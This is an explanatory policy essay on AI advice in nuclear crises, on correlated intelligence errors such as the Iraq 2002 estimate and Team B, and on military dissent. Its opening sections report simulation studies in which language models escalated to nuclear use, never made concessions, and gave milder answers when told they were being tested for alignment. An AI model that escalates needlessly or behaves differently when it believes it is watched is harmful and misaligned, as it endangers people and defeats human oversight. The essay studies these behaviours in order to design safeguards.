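Researchers have tested what language models do when they take the leader's place. In the best-known early experiment, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues (2024) had a model play eight fictional countries over 14 simulated days, choosing among 27 actions that ranged from negotiation to nuclear attack. They tested five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2.0. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) reports that every model escalated at first and none reduced the tension over the course of a game. The models chose violent actions less often than peaceful ones, but most occasionally chose an extreme one. Those models are now long out of date, but *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) reports that a 2025 study found similar behaviour in 12 later models.

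In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) set up longer contests between newer models. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games, totalling 329 turns, as leaders of two nuclear powers loosely based on the Cold War superpowers. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

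Tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield, were used in 95% of the games. In 76%, a player at least threatened a strategic nuclear strike. Players reached all-out nuclear war three times, once by choice and twice because of a rule that simulated accidents by sometimes making a move more severe than the player intended. No model ever chose any of the eight options that were concessions. The mildest move any model made was a return to the starting line, which accounted for 6.9% of choices. Nuclear threats and strikes usually failed as pressure, since opponents de-escalated after only 25% of them.

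GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of open-ended games but in every game with a time limit. Its opponents did not foresee the deadline's effect. In two games, Gemini cited GPT-5.2's unfulfilled threats and forecast a lesser move on the turn that ended in all-out war. In one of them, Gemini had noted that the empty threats might mask a real strike. An analyst can make the same mistake with a real government whose past restraint depended on circumstances that no longer hold.

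The rules of Payne's game partly explain the lack of concessions. After each turn, territory shifts towards the side that escalated further, and a large enough lead wins the game. A concession therefore loses territory and gains nothing. Kennedy's promise not to invade Cuba would have been a poor move in this game, though it helped end the real crisis.

Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, found far less nuclear use when they asked separate questions instead of running a continuous game. They put 151 scenarios to eight models and collected about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, every model chose nuclear use less than 2% of the time, although nuclear threats made up between 8% and 22% of answers, depending on the model. The researchers asked each question five times, and all five answers matched for only 43% of the escalation questions.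 For 24%, the same model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others, so a staff that asked only once could not tell whether the answer would change if they asked again.

The country's name also affected the models' answers. They chose a nuclear threat or strike in 31% of answers when they advised North Korea and in 10% when they advised the United States. Jensen and colleagues point out that some of this gap may reflect real differences in doctrine.

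Other experiments suggest that people can reduce escalation fairly easily. Elbaum and Panter repeated part of Rivera's design and told the model to think about de-escalation before acting. The average escalation score fell by 57%, and the model stopped taking nuclear actions. They conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. Their evidence comes from ten runs per setting with one small model, although they chose one with little safety training to make the test harder.

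Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, varied only the language in which models were told to reason. In a scenario where a nuclear strike on a defenceless opponent was unnecessary, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 93% of runs in English and 37% in Japanese. Five of the nine models launched most of the time in any language. This supports Elbaum and Panter's view that instructions matter, but it is less comforting than their result, because a staff officer could unintentionally change the advice by choosing a different language.

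For diplomats, the most relevant finding may be that communication makes attacks less likely. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, Chupilkin (2026) had four models play a simple game in which each player could attack or do nothing. A player did best by launching a surprise attack and worst by suffering one. Without communication, 65% of games ended in an attack. When players could send each other public messages, the share fell to 42.5%, even though the messages were not binding. When players knew that the game would last exactly ten rounds, every game ended in an attack, which fits Payne's finding about deadlines.

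### What the simulations cannot show

In most of these experiments the model made the decision itself, and none paired a model with a human leader and measured what the leader did. In a real crisis, a model would more likely draft an assessment or a list of options for officials, who might follow, dispute or ignore it. Jensen and colleagues add that a system with its own instructions, documents and tools may behave differently from the general models they tested.

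The list of options also affects the result. Jensen and colleagues gave their models no way to signal privately, consult allies or ask for more information. When they repeated some questions with "None of the above" added, models picked it in 14 of 24 answers about arms control, and in all 14 they proposed cooperating if certain conditions were met. Some of the models' apparent refusal to cooperate may therefore come from a missing option.

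Few human results exist to compare these rates with. Jensen and colleagues had no answers from people, but they cite a 2024 experiment by Max Lamparth and colleagues in which models playing a US-China war game could be more aggressive than national-security experts. The experiment supports concern about the models, but it covers one scenario and an older generation of software.

Test conditions can push results in either direction. Touchent presented the nuclear decision as a board game because several models refused to answer a direct question, so the launch rates may be higher than they would be for a decision presented as real. But a model may seem safer when it is told it is being tested. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 models how willing they were to start a war, on a scale from 0 to 100. Adding one sentence telling the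 model that it was being "tested for alignment with human values" lowered the average from 20.7 to 7.3.

Neither Payne's 95% nor the 2% from Jensen and colleagues can be read as the chance that a real adviser's software would recommend a nuclear strike. But the experiments do show that the same facts can produce different advice when the wording or deadline changes, or when the model is run again. Someone on a crisis team needs to see those details and have the standing to question them.

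### A diplomat on the crisis team

A workable procedure starts in peacetime. The foreign minister names several diplomats who know the likely adversaries, gets them clearance to see the software, and keeps one on call at all times. They report to the foreign ministry, so the defence ministry does not control their promotions. In a crisis, the procedure has four steps:

1. The diplomat sees the system's inputs, including the age of each source, the exact question that the staff typed and the options they allowed. The diplomat notes a first impression before opening the system's answer, so that the answer does not steer it.
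2. The staff show the system's reading, with every answer from several identical runs. They also run the question without its deadline and with the two countries' names exchanged.
3. The diplomat writes a rival explanation of the same evidence, on one page, and lists what the adversary would probably do next under each explanation. The leader receives both readings together.
4. Before any irreversible step, the diplomat can require the government to contact the adversary. Afterwards the leader decides.

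Irreversible steps would include attacking another state's territory or forces, or sabotaging its warning systems. A public ultimatum probably counts too, because a leader can rarely withdraw one without humiliation.

The rival explanation also guards against a common statistical mistake. In an invented example, the warning sign is that the adversary's mobile missile launchers leave their bases. A system trained only on past attacks may rate this as alarming because launchers leave before nine attacks in ten. But a government that fears an attack also moves its launchers, to protect them, and the system has no data on how often that happens. The diplomat can at least estimate it. The table covers 1,000 invented crises, in 100 of which the adversary is planning to attack.

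| Stage (invented numbers) | Adversary plans an attack | Adversary fears an attack | Share planning an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| All crises | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| Launchers leave their bases | 90 | 540 | 14% |
| Launchers return when asked | 9 | 378 | 2% |
| Launchers stay out when asked | 81 | 162 | 33% |

In the example, the movement of the launchers raises the chance of an attack only from 10% to 14%, because six in ten frightened governments would also move theirs. The diplomat can learn more by asking the adversary to send some launchers back in return for a matching step. 70% of frightened governments would agree, as would 10% of those planning an attack, as a ruse. Agreement lowers the estimate to 2%, and refusal raises it to 33%. A promise of peaceful intentions would be less informative, because an attacker can make one without giving anything up. The KGB's RYAN model had no obvious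 way to take in an agreement or a refusal.

Leaders aren't given these percentages in a real crisis, and a diplomat's estimates can be badly wrong. Writing the estimates down still helps, because the leader can see which assumption the conclusion depends on. If the diplomat thought only one frightened government in ten would move its launchers, the same sign would imply a 50% chance of an attack.

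### When there is little time

Contact can reveal what a government knows and give the adversary time to hide, prepare or strike first. When Kennedy met the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, on 18 October 1962, he did not mention the missiles, because he wanted to choose a response before Moscow learned of the discovery. The procedure allows such a delay because it requires contact only before an irreversible step, not as soon as a problem appears. Even so, a government that has to make contact before an air strike loses some surprise. An adversary that knows the rule could also keep talking to gain time.

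In some cases there is no time. A land-based nuclear missile takes about half an hour to travel between Russia and the United States, and an air-defence battery may have only seconds to respond. The rule should therefore exempt shooting down incoming weapons. It should not automatically exempt a strike on the country believed to have sent them, because the warning may be false.

For everything else, the government can set a time limit, such as two hours, after which the leader may go ahead if the adversary has not answered. The leader could also waive contact by signing a short statement of the reason, which would be filed with the diplomat's rival explanation. A leader who waived contact every time would make the rule useless, but a legislature could at least see the pattern in the file.

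The diplomat should also ask who set the deadline. The adversary may have set it, as when its missiles are about to become operational, but it may also come from the government's own timetable, which a leader can change. Kennedy later said that he would probably have chosen less wisely if he had been forced to act within the first day. Historians' later findings support him. The Soviet Union had more than 40,000 troops in Cuba, several times the American estimate, and those troops had tactical nuclear weapons.

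Preparation shortens the delay more than anything else. Diplomats can write in advance rival explanations for the most likely warning signs, and staff can test the communication lines every week. During the Cuban crisis, Khrushchev's letter of 26 October took about 12 hours to reach Kennedy in full. The following year, the two governments set up the first hotline, a direct teletype link.

### Limits agreed between states

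Diplomats can also agree on limits before a crisis. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi met in Peru and affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) describes this as an agreement to keep AI out of nuclear command and control, but the public statement was narrower. Like the Senate's draft ban on AI launch decisions, it still allows software to rank the options. It is not a treaty and gives neither side a way to inspect the other's systems.

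It was still an achievement, given how badly earlier talks had gone. When the two governments met in Switzerland in 2024, the Chinese delegation treated American worries about runaway AI as almost theoretical and turned to US export controls, according to people who attended. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told the newspaper that Chinese officials tend to see American proposals for limits as a trap. By August 2026, according to Jensen and colleagues, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states had promised human control in some form, all but Israel and North Korea.

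Presidents Trump and Xi went a step further in September 2026 by announcing regular talks and a communication channel for AI incidents. The official texts, quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), differ slightly. The White House calls the subject "super intelligence" and China calls it AI. The Greek site InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) noted that the announcement did not specify when the channel would start, which incidents would qualify or what each side would disclose.

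*US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), published by the Russian state outlet Sputnik on 11 November, quoted the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, as saying that the dialogue had begun. He said the two countries were still establishing the channel. The next exchange was due in November, and it is not publicly clear whether it took place.

The channel could help with the kind of accident that Payne built into his games, where one side had information that its move was unintended and the other saw only an attack. But a government can only warn about an incident it knows about. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both countries first need rules requiring their AI companies to report serious incidents. They would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one warns the other. Most of the examples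 experts gave VOA involve civilian systems, such as a runaway AI agent or a cyberattack that shuts down a hospital, though Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, a research institute, added that an incident affecting nuclear command systems should quickly reach both leaders. It is unclear whether an ordinary military mistake, such as a drone misidentifying a ship, would call for a warning.

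The United Nations talks on autonomous weapons have lasted more than a decade and involve far more countries. They take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that at the treaty's review conference in Geneva in November 2026, about 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reports that Russia's procedural objections also forced several formal meetings to be cancelled.

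After negotiating through the night, the delegates reached a compromise on 21 November. A group of government experts now has two years to develop an international instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding. News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a significant achievement and said a binding agreement remained possible. The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate one, pointing out that 163 states had supported such negotiations in a General Assembly committee the month before. Both assessments are fair, because the experts have a firmer task than before, but any government that resisted binding rules in Geneva can do so again in 2028.

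Some observers and former military officials want states to prepare a process outside the convention, according to InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026). Supporters of bans on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions left the same forum and wrote their own treaties in 1997 and 2008. The United States, Russia and China joined neither, and in 2025 five European states that border Russia began to withdraw from the mine treaty because they feared an attack. A separate treaty on autonomous weapons could therefore come sooner and be stricter, but it would probably lack the countries that build most of these weapons. If it covered only weapons, it would still allow governments to use software to interpret an adversary's intentions.

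## A second, independent intelligence assessment

A diplomat who writes a rival explanation during a crisis still gets most of the facts from the intelligence services, so their mistakes can mislead the diplomat too. A second service can catch a mistake only if it hasn't made the same one. Leaders would learn more by asking whether the agencies that agree on a judgment could all be wrong for the same reason than by asking how many agree, as they often do.

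### When two assessors are wrong together

Suppose two agencies answer yes-or-no questions, such as whether a country is building a nuclear bomb, and each is wrong with probability p. If their errors are unrelated, both are wrong with probability p × p. If their errors tend to coincide, both are wrong more often:

probability that both are wrong = p² + r·p(1 − p)

Here r is the correlation between the two agencies' errors. It is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if the agencies always err on the same questions. The formula follows from the definition of correlation. If an error counts as 1 and a correct answer as 0, the covariance of the agencies' errors is the probability that both are wrong, minus p². Dividing this covariance by p(1 − p), the variance of each agency's errors, gives r.

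The table shows the results when each agency is wrong 20% of the time.

| Correlation of errors (r) | Both wrong | They disagree | Chance of error when they agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 32% | 6% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 16% | 14% |
| 0.9 | 18% | 3% | 19% |

When the errors are unrelated, agreement between the agencies cuts the risk of error from 20% to 6%. When the errors have a correlation of 0.9, agreement cuts the risk only to 19%, so the second agency adds confidence but little accuracy. The agencies' answers don't show how correlated their errors are. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026) point out in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* that a panel that is unanimously wrong looks the same as one that is unanimously right.

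A second agency's independence can be worth more than its accuracy. If the first agency gets 20 out of 100 questions wrong, a second agency that is wrong 30% of the time, but whose errors are unrelated to the first's, would get 14 of those 20 right. A second agency as accurate as the first, but whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 with the first's, would get only 8 of them right. The drawback is that the less accurate agency would also dispute 24 of the first agency's correct answers instead of 8, and someone would have to look into each dispute.

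Correlation between the agencies' errors comes from whatever they share. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each agency is wrong on 20 questions in 100, and that 10 of those mistakes come from a database both of them use. On the other 90 questions, each agency makes 10 mistakes independently, and both are wrong on the same question about once. Both are therefore wrong on about 11 questions in total, a correlation of 0.44. Replacing one agency's analysts or software would not remove the 10 shared mistakes, and it would not have corrected the outdated entry for the school at Minab.

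A shared contractor can have a similar effect even if the agencies collect their own data. If the same company writes both agencies' definition of a suspicious site, both will tend to misjudge the same sites. A shared AI model would also introduce the same errors into both agencies' analysis of any material they use it to process.

### Shared errors between language models

Recent research suggests that buying models from different companies reduces the correlation between their errors less than one would expect. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had guessed. More accurate models shared more errors, even when they came from different companies.

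Newer models show the same pattern. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked models to judge which of two answers was better. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. By the formula, two such models with an error rate of 8% would both be wrong on 4.8% of questions, compared with 0.6% if their errors were unrelated. Across a wider set of leading models, the correlation was 0.42 between companies and 0.40 within one company, so changing supplier made practically no difference.

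The most independent pairs combined a leading model with a small open-weight model (one published for anyone to run). Their errors had a correlation of only 0.07. But the small models were right just 66% of the time, so they would raise many false alarms.

Adding more models doesn't solve the problem either. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found that nine models from seven families provided about as much information as two independent ones. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent models of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time.

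Forecasting is closer to intelligence work. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, gave three models 568 questions about events whose outcomes were already known. The models' errors had a correlation of 0.77, compared with the range of 0.1 to 0.3 that Spiro cites for human forecasters. An error here is how far a forecast probability was from the outcome, so these correlations do not fit directly into the formula. The models, which include GPT-4o, are also now old.

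None of these studies used secret intelligence, and they gave every model the same questions. Two agencies could give their models different evidence, which would probably lower the correlation. But if both agencies give their models the same reports, the correlation found in these studies is a reason for concern.

Voting can also reject a correct answer. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models was right 84% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. For 98% of the questions, at least one model had the correct answer, but the others often outvoted it.

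### The Iraq weapons estimate of 2002

In October 2002, five months before the invasion of Iraq, US intelligence agencies produced a National Intelligence Estimate, a joint judgment that can include dissents. According to *Case Study*, the Iraq chapter of a presidential commission's report, the agencies judged that Iraq had biological weapons, had restarted its nuclear programme and could have a bomb by the end of the decade.

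The nuclear judgment rested mainly on high-strength aluminium tubes that Iraq had tried to buy. The CIA believed the tubes were parts for centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium, and argued that their precise dimensions allowed no other interpretation. Experts from the Energy Department, which runs the US nuclear weapons laboratories, reviewed the CIA's analysis and disagreed. As the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Evidence on Iraq’s Aluminum Tubes Misrepresented* explains, they found the dimensions far from ideal for a centrifuge. They thought the tubes were more likely casings for ordinary rockets.

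The State Department's Bureau of Intelligence and Research (INR) agreed with them about the tubes. Its analysts also did not think the evidence showed that Iraq had restarted its nuclear programme at all, and they considered reports that Iraq had sought uranium in Africa highly dubious.

The Energy Department rejected the most important evidence that Iraq was rebuilding its programme but still endorsed the conclusion, citing other activities. The Carnegie Endowment (2005) quotes an intelligence officer who told the commission that this position had "made sense politically but not substantively." An analyst said the department did not want to dispute the conclusion just before a war. Only INR disputed it.

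INR's main dissent appeared in a box at the end of the estimate's key judgments, and its doubts about the uranium were in an annex. Both were classified. But according to the National Journal (2006), President Bush received a one-page summary in early October that mentioned that the Energy Department and INR thought the tubes were for conventional weapons.

The Carnegie Endowment (2004) compared the classified estimate with the public version released that month and found that the public version omitted the dissents by INR, the Energy Department and the Air Force. Where agencies disagreed, it used phrases such as "most analysts assess." It also stated some judgments as facts. The classified text read "We assess that Baghdad has begun renewed production" of several chemical agents, and the public text dropped "We assess that."

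The dissent changed little, partly because it came late. Officials had begun citing the tubes publicly in early September, before the estimate was finished. The Institute for Science and International Security (2003), a research group that publicised the disagreement, reports that officials at first spoke as if nobody disagreed and later tried to discredit the experts who did. Congress authorised the war within two weeks of the estimate, and few members had reportedly opened the classified text.

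The number of agencies in the majority also made its case look stronger than it was. Brookings' *Technical Difficulties* identifies an error in one of the supporting facts. In 2001 the Defense Intelligence Agency compared the Iraqi tubes with a well-known centrifuge design and gave that design's wall thickness as 2.8 millimetres, close to that of the tubes. The actual thickness was about 1 millimetre. The 2002 estimate included the wrong figure, and every agency that relied on that figure shared the mistake.

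Finally, nobody was required to respond to the dissenters. The CIA left INR's doubts about the uranium out of its analysis of Iraq's weapons declaration that December, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iraq Intelligence Failures*. In February 2003 Secretary of State Colin Powell, whose department included INR, presented the tubes to the UN Security Council as evidence against Iraq, although he acknowledged that experts disagreed about them.

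After the invasion, inspectors found no active nuclear programme. INR had been right about that, but it had agreed with the other agencies that Iraq had biological weapons. Much of the evidence for those weapons came from one Iraqi defector, code-named Curveball, who had made up his story. INR had its own analysts and answered to its own department, but on this question it depended on the same source as the other agencies.

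Historians disagree about how much politics shaped the estimate. The presidential commission blamed poor analysis and management, and found no case in which political pressure made analysts change a judgment. The Carnegie Endowment objects that the same managers and methods had produced more cautious estimates until 2001. Both could be partly right, since an agency may adjust its position without anyone asking it to, as the Energy Department's compromise suggests.

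### Team B

Outside analysts can also make an estimate worse. In 1975 the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, which later studied the Soviet war scare, suspected the CIA of underestimating Soviet forces and proposed that outsiders write a competing assessment. CIA director William Colby refused, but his successor, George H. W. Bush, agreed the following year. The Los Angeles Times (1993) attributes the change to election-year pressure on President Ford from the right of his party.

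Two of the three outside teams studied air defence and missile accuracy. The third, led by the Harvard historian Richard Pipes, studied Soviet objectives and became famous as Team B. It had access to the CIA's intelligence but started from different assumptions. One sensible complaint, reported in the introduction to excerpts in the National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025), was that analysts looked at each Soviet weapons programme in isolation.

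Team B's own conclusions were much less reliable. The team expected a large and growing Soviet economy to pay for rapid military expansion, and it forecast about twice as many of one new bomber as the Soviet Union built. When it found no evidence of a new Soviet system for detecting submarines, it suggested that the Soviets might already have deployed one without the Americans noticing. By that reasoning, a lack of evidence can never lower an estimate of the threat. The encyclopedia article *Team B* quotes the scholar Raymond Garthoff, who concluded after the records became public that "virtually all" of the team's criticisms had been wrong.

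Papers that the CIA released in 2001 show that its own analysts had also overestimated Soviet power, according to Reuters' *CIA Releases Secret Cold War Documents About Soviets* (2001). Team B's assumptions differed from the CIA's, but they pushed an estimate that was already too high even higher.

In *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode*, the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence accepted that outside review was legitimate and that some of the criticisms were valid, especially the technical ones. It objected to how the organisers had set up the exercise, which left Team B representing only one segment of opinion. If a team would call an estimate too soft whatever the evidence, its disagreement is not evidence that the estimate is too soft, though its arguments may still be worth checking one by one. INR's dissent in 2002 was more informative because INR disputed the nuclear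 judgment while accepting others.

### Israel's devil's advocates

Israel has a permanent unit for challenging its intelligence assessments. In October 1973, Egypt and Syria attacked by surprise after Israeli military intelligence had judged war unlikely. According to Al Majalla, military intelligence created a small department in 1974 to contradict its other branches' assessments, as the commission that investigated the failure had recommended. The department's nickname, Ipcha Mistabra, is roughly Aramaic for "the opposite turned out to be true."

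The reforms also gave Israel more than one source of analysis. Bar (2024) recounts in *7 October* that the Mossad and the Shin Bet, the foreign and domestic intelligence services, gained analysts who could report directly to political leaders. Over the years, analysis drifted back to consensus. The challenge unit lost staff, and its commander's rank fell.

The Cipher Brief's *One Year Later* reports that the unit had only a handful of staff by the time Hamas attacked on 7 October 2023. Its head still warned four times in the preceding three weeks that Hamas could soon start a confrontation, according to a report by Israel's Channel 12 relayed in The Times of Israel's *Head of IDF Devil’s Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn*. Two of the warnings were letters to all senior military and political decision-makers.

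These warnings look better in hindsight than they may have at the time. They reportedly concerned a possible confrontation rather than a mass invasion on a particular date. The public also does not know how often the unit had warned of attacks that never came. Since the unit's job is to contradict, a busy reader could have taken its letters as routine.

But officers also dismissed people who had no such role. A sergeant in Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, warned superiors three times in six months about Hamas exercises that simulated raids, according to Lawfare. The Institute for Defense Analyses quotes a lieutenant colonel's reply: "It sounds imaginary to me." Soldiers who watched the border also reported suspicious activity. CTC Sentinel (2024) attributes the surprise to several problems among both politicians and intelligence officers, so the weakness of one small unit doesn't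 fully explain it.

### Assigned and sincere dissent

Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes an experiment by Charlan Nemeth and colleagues that compared sincere dissent with assigned dissent. Participants discussed how much compensation to award in a legal case, and the experimenters had written the other members' arguments in advance. In some groups one member dissented sincerely, and in others a member made the same arguments after being asked to play devil's advocate.

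Although the arguments were identical, sincere dissent led participants to consider more sides of the question, while the devil's advocate mainly led them to think of more reasons for their original view. In a later experiment, sincere dissent also produced more and better solutions than a devil's advocate did, even when the group knew that the advocate held the assigned view. Nemeth explains in Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making* that people cannot really argue with someone who is pretending.

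Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey found a similar difference among 201 employees and managers. Groups whose members really disagreed were less likely to look only for information that supported their preferred option. Having a devil's advocate also reduced this tendency, but by less.

These were short experiments in small groups, and nobody's career depended on the outcome. In a real agency, assigned dissent is safer than sincere dissent, which carries a personal risk, because the person objecting is only doing a job. A sensible compromise is to find analysts who already disagree and officially assign them to make their case.

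### The dismissals of 2025

The risk to sincere dissenters became clearer in May 2025. The Trump administration had justified deporting Venezuelan migrants partly by claiming that a Venezuelan gang, Tren de Aragua, was invading the United States. An assessment by the National Intelligence Council, which coordinates judgments across the US intelligence agencies, undercut this claim, and the government released a declassified version. About a week later, Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, fired the council's acting chair, Mike Collins, and his deputy, Maria Langan-Riekhof, who each had more than 25 years of experience.

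Gabbard's office said it dismissed the two National Intelligence Council officials because they opposed Trump, according to AP's *Gabbard fires 2 top intelligence officials, changes who preps Trump’s daily brief* (2025). Nextgov's *US spy chief fires heads of intelligence body* (2025) reports that the stated aim was to end the "weaponization and politicization" of intelligence. Gabbard also moved the council from the CIA's offices to her own, according to The Hill's *Gabbard fires top National Intelligence Council officials*. Critics worried that the wider campaign against leaks and alleged bias was driving out experienced people, Lillis writes in *Gabbard fires two senior intelligence officials focused on assessing threats to US*.

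In August Hegseth removed Lieutenant General Jeffrey Kruse, the head of the Defense Intelligence Agency. Two months earlier, the agency had estimated in a leaked preliminary assessment that US strikes had set back Iran's nuclear programme by only a few months, while Trump said they had obliterated it. Officials cited a loss of confidence in Kruse and gave no detailed explanation.

The timing does not prove that the assessments caused either removal, and politically biased analysis would be a good reason to replace senior officials. But other analysts can draw the same lesson from the removals as military lawyers could from their colleagues' departures. If analysts in two agencies soften their judgments to avoid angering the same president, they will make the same errors even if they use different sources and software.

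### Designing a second assessment

Separate sources matter most. The second service should have some collection of its own and access to original reports, because a summary may already contain the first service's mistakes. Each major judgment should come with a list of the sources that both services used. In 2002 such a list might have shown how many agencies depended on Curveball. Complete separation would be expensive and would stop the services from warning each other about bad sources, so a government could start by separating the sources for the judgments most likely to lead to war.

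The next step is to use a separate model, and a different brand name is not enough to show that it is separate. The government can test two systems on 200 past questions with known answers. If each gets 40 wrong and their errors are unrelated, both would be wrong on about 8 of the same questions. Twenty-four shared errors would indicate a correlation of 0.5, and 37 would indicate 0.9. The testers should choose questions whose answers the models cannot have seen in training. Spiro flagged 27% of the forecasting questions as probably leaked in this way.

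Like the diplomat on the crisis team, analysts in the second service should record their own judgment before they see any system's answer. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, tested a similar arrangement in which a person and an AI judged each case separately and a second person decided when they disagreed. In all ten datasets, this was more accurate than giving the first person the AI's advice, by about 4.5 percentage points overall. But when the AI was wrong, the arrangement did about 12 points worse than giving advice, partly because the second person often made the same mistake as the AI. For a decision about war, disagreement should therefore lead to more investigation instead of a deciding vote.

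The second service also needs a budget outside the defence ministry. Half of the 18 US intelligence agencies belong to the Department of Defense, and a minister who pays for both assessments can cut funding for the unwelcome one without disputing its findings. The budget should specify a minimum staff, since Israel's unit continued to exist on paper after losing most of its influence. But a separate budget protects the service only from the defence ministry, and Collins lost his job even though he did not work for the Pentagon.

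To avoid another Team B, the service should recruit people with a range of views and keep a record of its forecasts. The record should include the times the service agreed with the main assessment, so leaders can tell whether its objections are selective or automatic.

Finally, dissent should appear on the same page as the main judgment in every version of an estimate. If the details are secret, the public version can still state which agency disagrees and about what. Staff who use AI to condense an estimate should check that the summary keeps the dissent. The agencies in the majority should have to answer the dissent in writing and say what evidence would change their minds.

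Under this rule, readers of the 2002 estimate would have learned on the first page that the Energy Department, which runs the nuclear laboratories, thought the tubes were for rockets. That might not have changed Bush's mind, because his one-page summary already mentioned the disagreement. It would have mattered more to the public, who had only the version without the dissents, and to any members of Congress who relied on that version when they voted.

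## Officers who refuse or report

An officer who argues against a decision and loses may be ordered to carry it out, while an analyst in the same position has usually done everything the job requires. An officer who still objects can refuse, report the matter to someone outside the chain of command, or leave. The law treats each of these acts differently, and all are riskier than advising against the plan beforehand.

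### Four forms of dissent

Armed forces expect officers to advise against a plan they think will fail, usually in private, and to carry it out if the commander lawfully orders them to. Objecting publicly is riskier. For example, US law makes it a crime for a commissioned officer to use contemptuous words about the president.

*Refusing an order* is generally lawful only if the order is unlawful, and the person who refuses bears the risk of being wrong. American military law presumes that an order is lawful unless it is "patently illegal", such as an order to commit a crime, according to lawyers cited by Rizzo in *Judge halts Hegseth’s bid to punish Sen. Kelly for video message*. A military judge may not decide whether the order was lawful until the officer's court-martial. Obeying is also risky, because soldiers who commit a crime under orders have no defence if they knew the order was unlawful,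 or if a person of ordinary sense would have known. A court-martial convicted Lieutenant William Calley of murder for his part in the 1968 massacre at My Lai, in Vietnam, although he claimed to have followed orders.

Under German law, soldiers must not obey an order that would make them commit a crime, and need not obey one that violates human dignity. In 2003 Major Florian Pfaff stopped working on a military software project because he feared it would support the Iraq war. A military court demoted him, but in 2005 the Federal Administrative Court cleared him on grounds of freedom of conscience.

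These rules work best when an order is obviously criminal, but an order based on a software error usually looks lawful. The crews who launched the missiles at Minab would have had no reason to refuse if all they saw was coordinates and a file describing a Revolutionary Guard facility. For most AI errors, an officer therefore needs someone to check the evidence more than they need a right to refuse.

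*Reporting outside the chain of command* has legal protection if the report goes to the right person. US service members may contact a member of Congress or an inspector general, and their superiors may not retaliate. Intelligence employees can take an "urgent concern" to their agency's inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether it is credible. The agency's head then has seven days to send it to the congressional intelligence committees. Secret information may go only to people cleared to receive it, so an officer who gives a target file to a newspaper can go to prison even if the file is wrong. German soldiers can write directly to a parliamentary commissioner without telling their superiors.

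Resigning ends an officer's part in a policy without obstructing it. But an American officer may still owe years of service, and the government can decline a resignation. The historian Richard Kohn and other scholars think senior officers should not resign in protest, because a general who threatens to leave can put political pressure on an elected leader. Supporters of such resignations reply that nobody should have to pretend to believe in a policy they find indefensible.

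An officer who leaves quietly avoids the political pressure but tells the public little. Admiral Alvin Holsey, the head of US Southern Command, announced in October 2025 that he would retire about two years early, while US forces were attacking boats suspected of carrying drugs. He gave no public reason. *Appeals court appears poised to reject Hegseth's bid to punish Mark Kelly* (Cole, 2026) lists the commander of Southern Command among the officials who questioned whether those strikes were legal.

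### When resistance undermines elected government

Voters can't replace a general, so if officers defeat a lawful policy because they think it unwise, an election no longer settles what the armed forces do. In 1827 the US Supreme Court held that subordinate officers have no right to review the president's decision "and in effect to defeat it." Maurer quotes the judgment in *The Generals’ Constitution in Extremis* and describes some practical problems caused by conflict between officers and civilian leaders. The leaders may stop trusting military advice, and officers may "slow-roll" projects they dislike. Slow-rolling is harder to correct than open refusal because the officers never have to admit or defend it.

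Officers who follow their own judgment are not always more humane than their civilian superiors. In 1932 General Douglas MacArthur cleared a camp of unemployed veterans in Washington, although President Hoover had reportedly ordered him not to cross the river to reach it.

Maurer is mainly concerned with orders to use force inside the United States that look lawful but threaten civil rights. Senior officers resisted several such plans in 2020. He proposes a law giving senior officers a limited safe harbour if they defy such orders, so that they no longer have to guess where their duty lies. The law would do little for a junior officer who doubts a target abroad.

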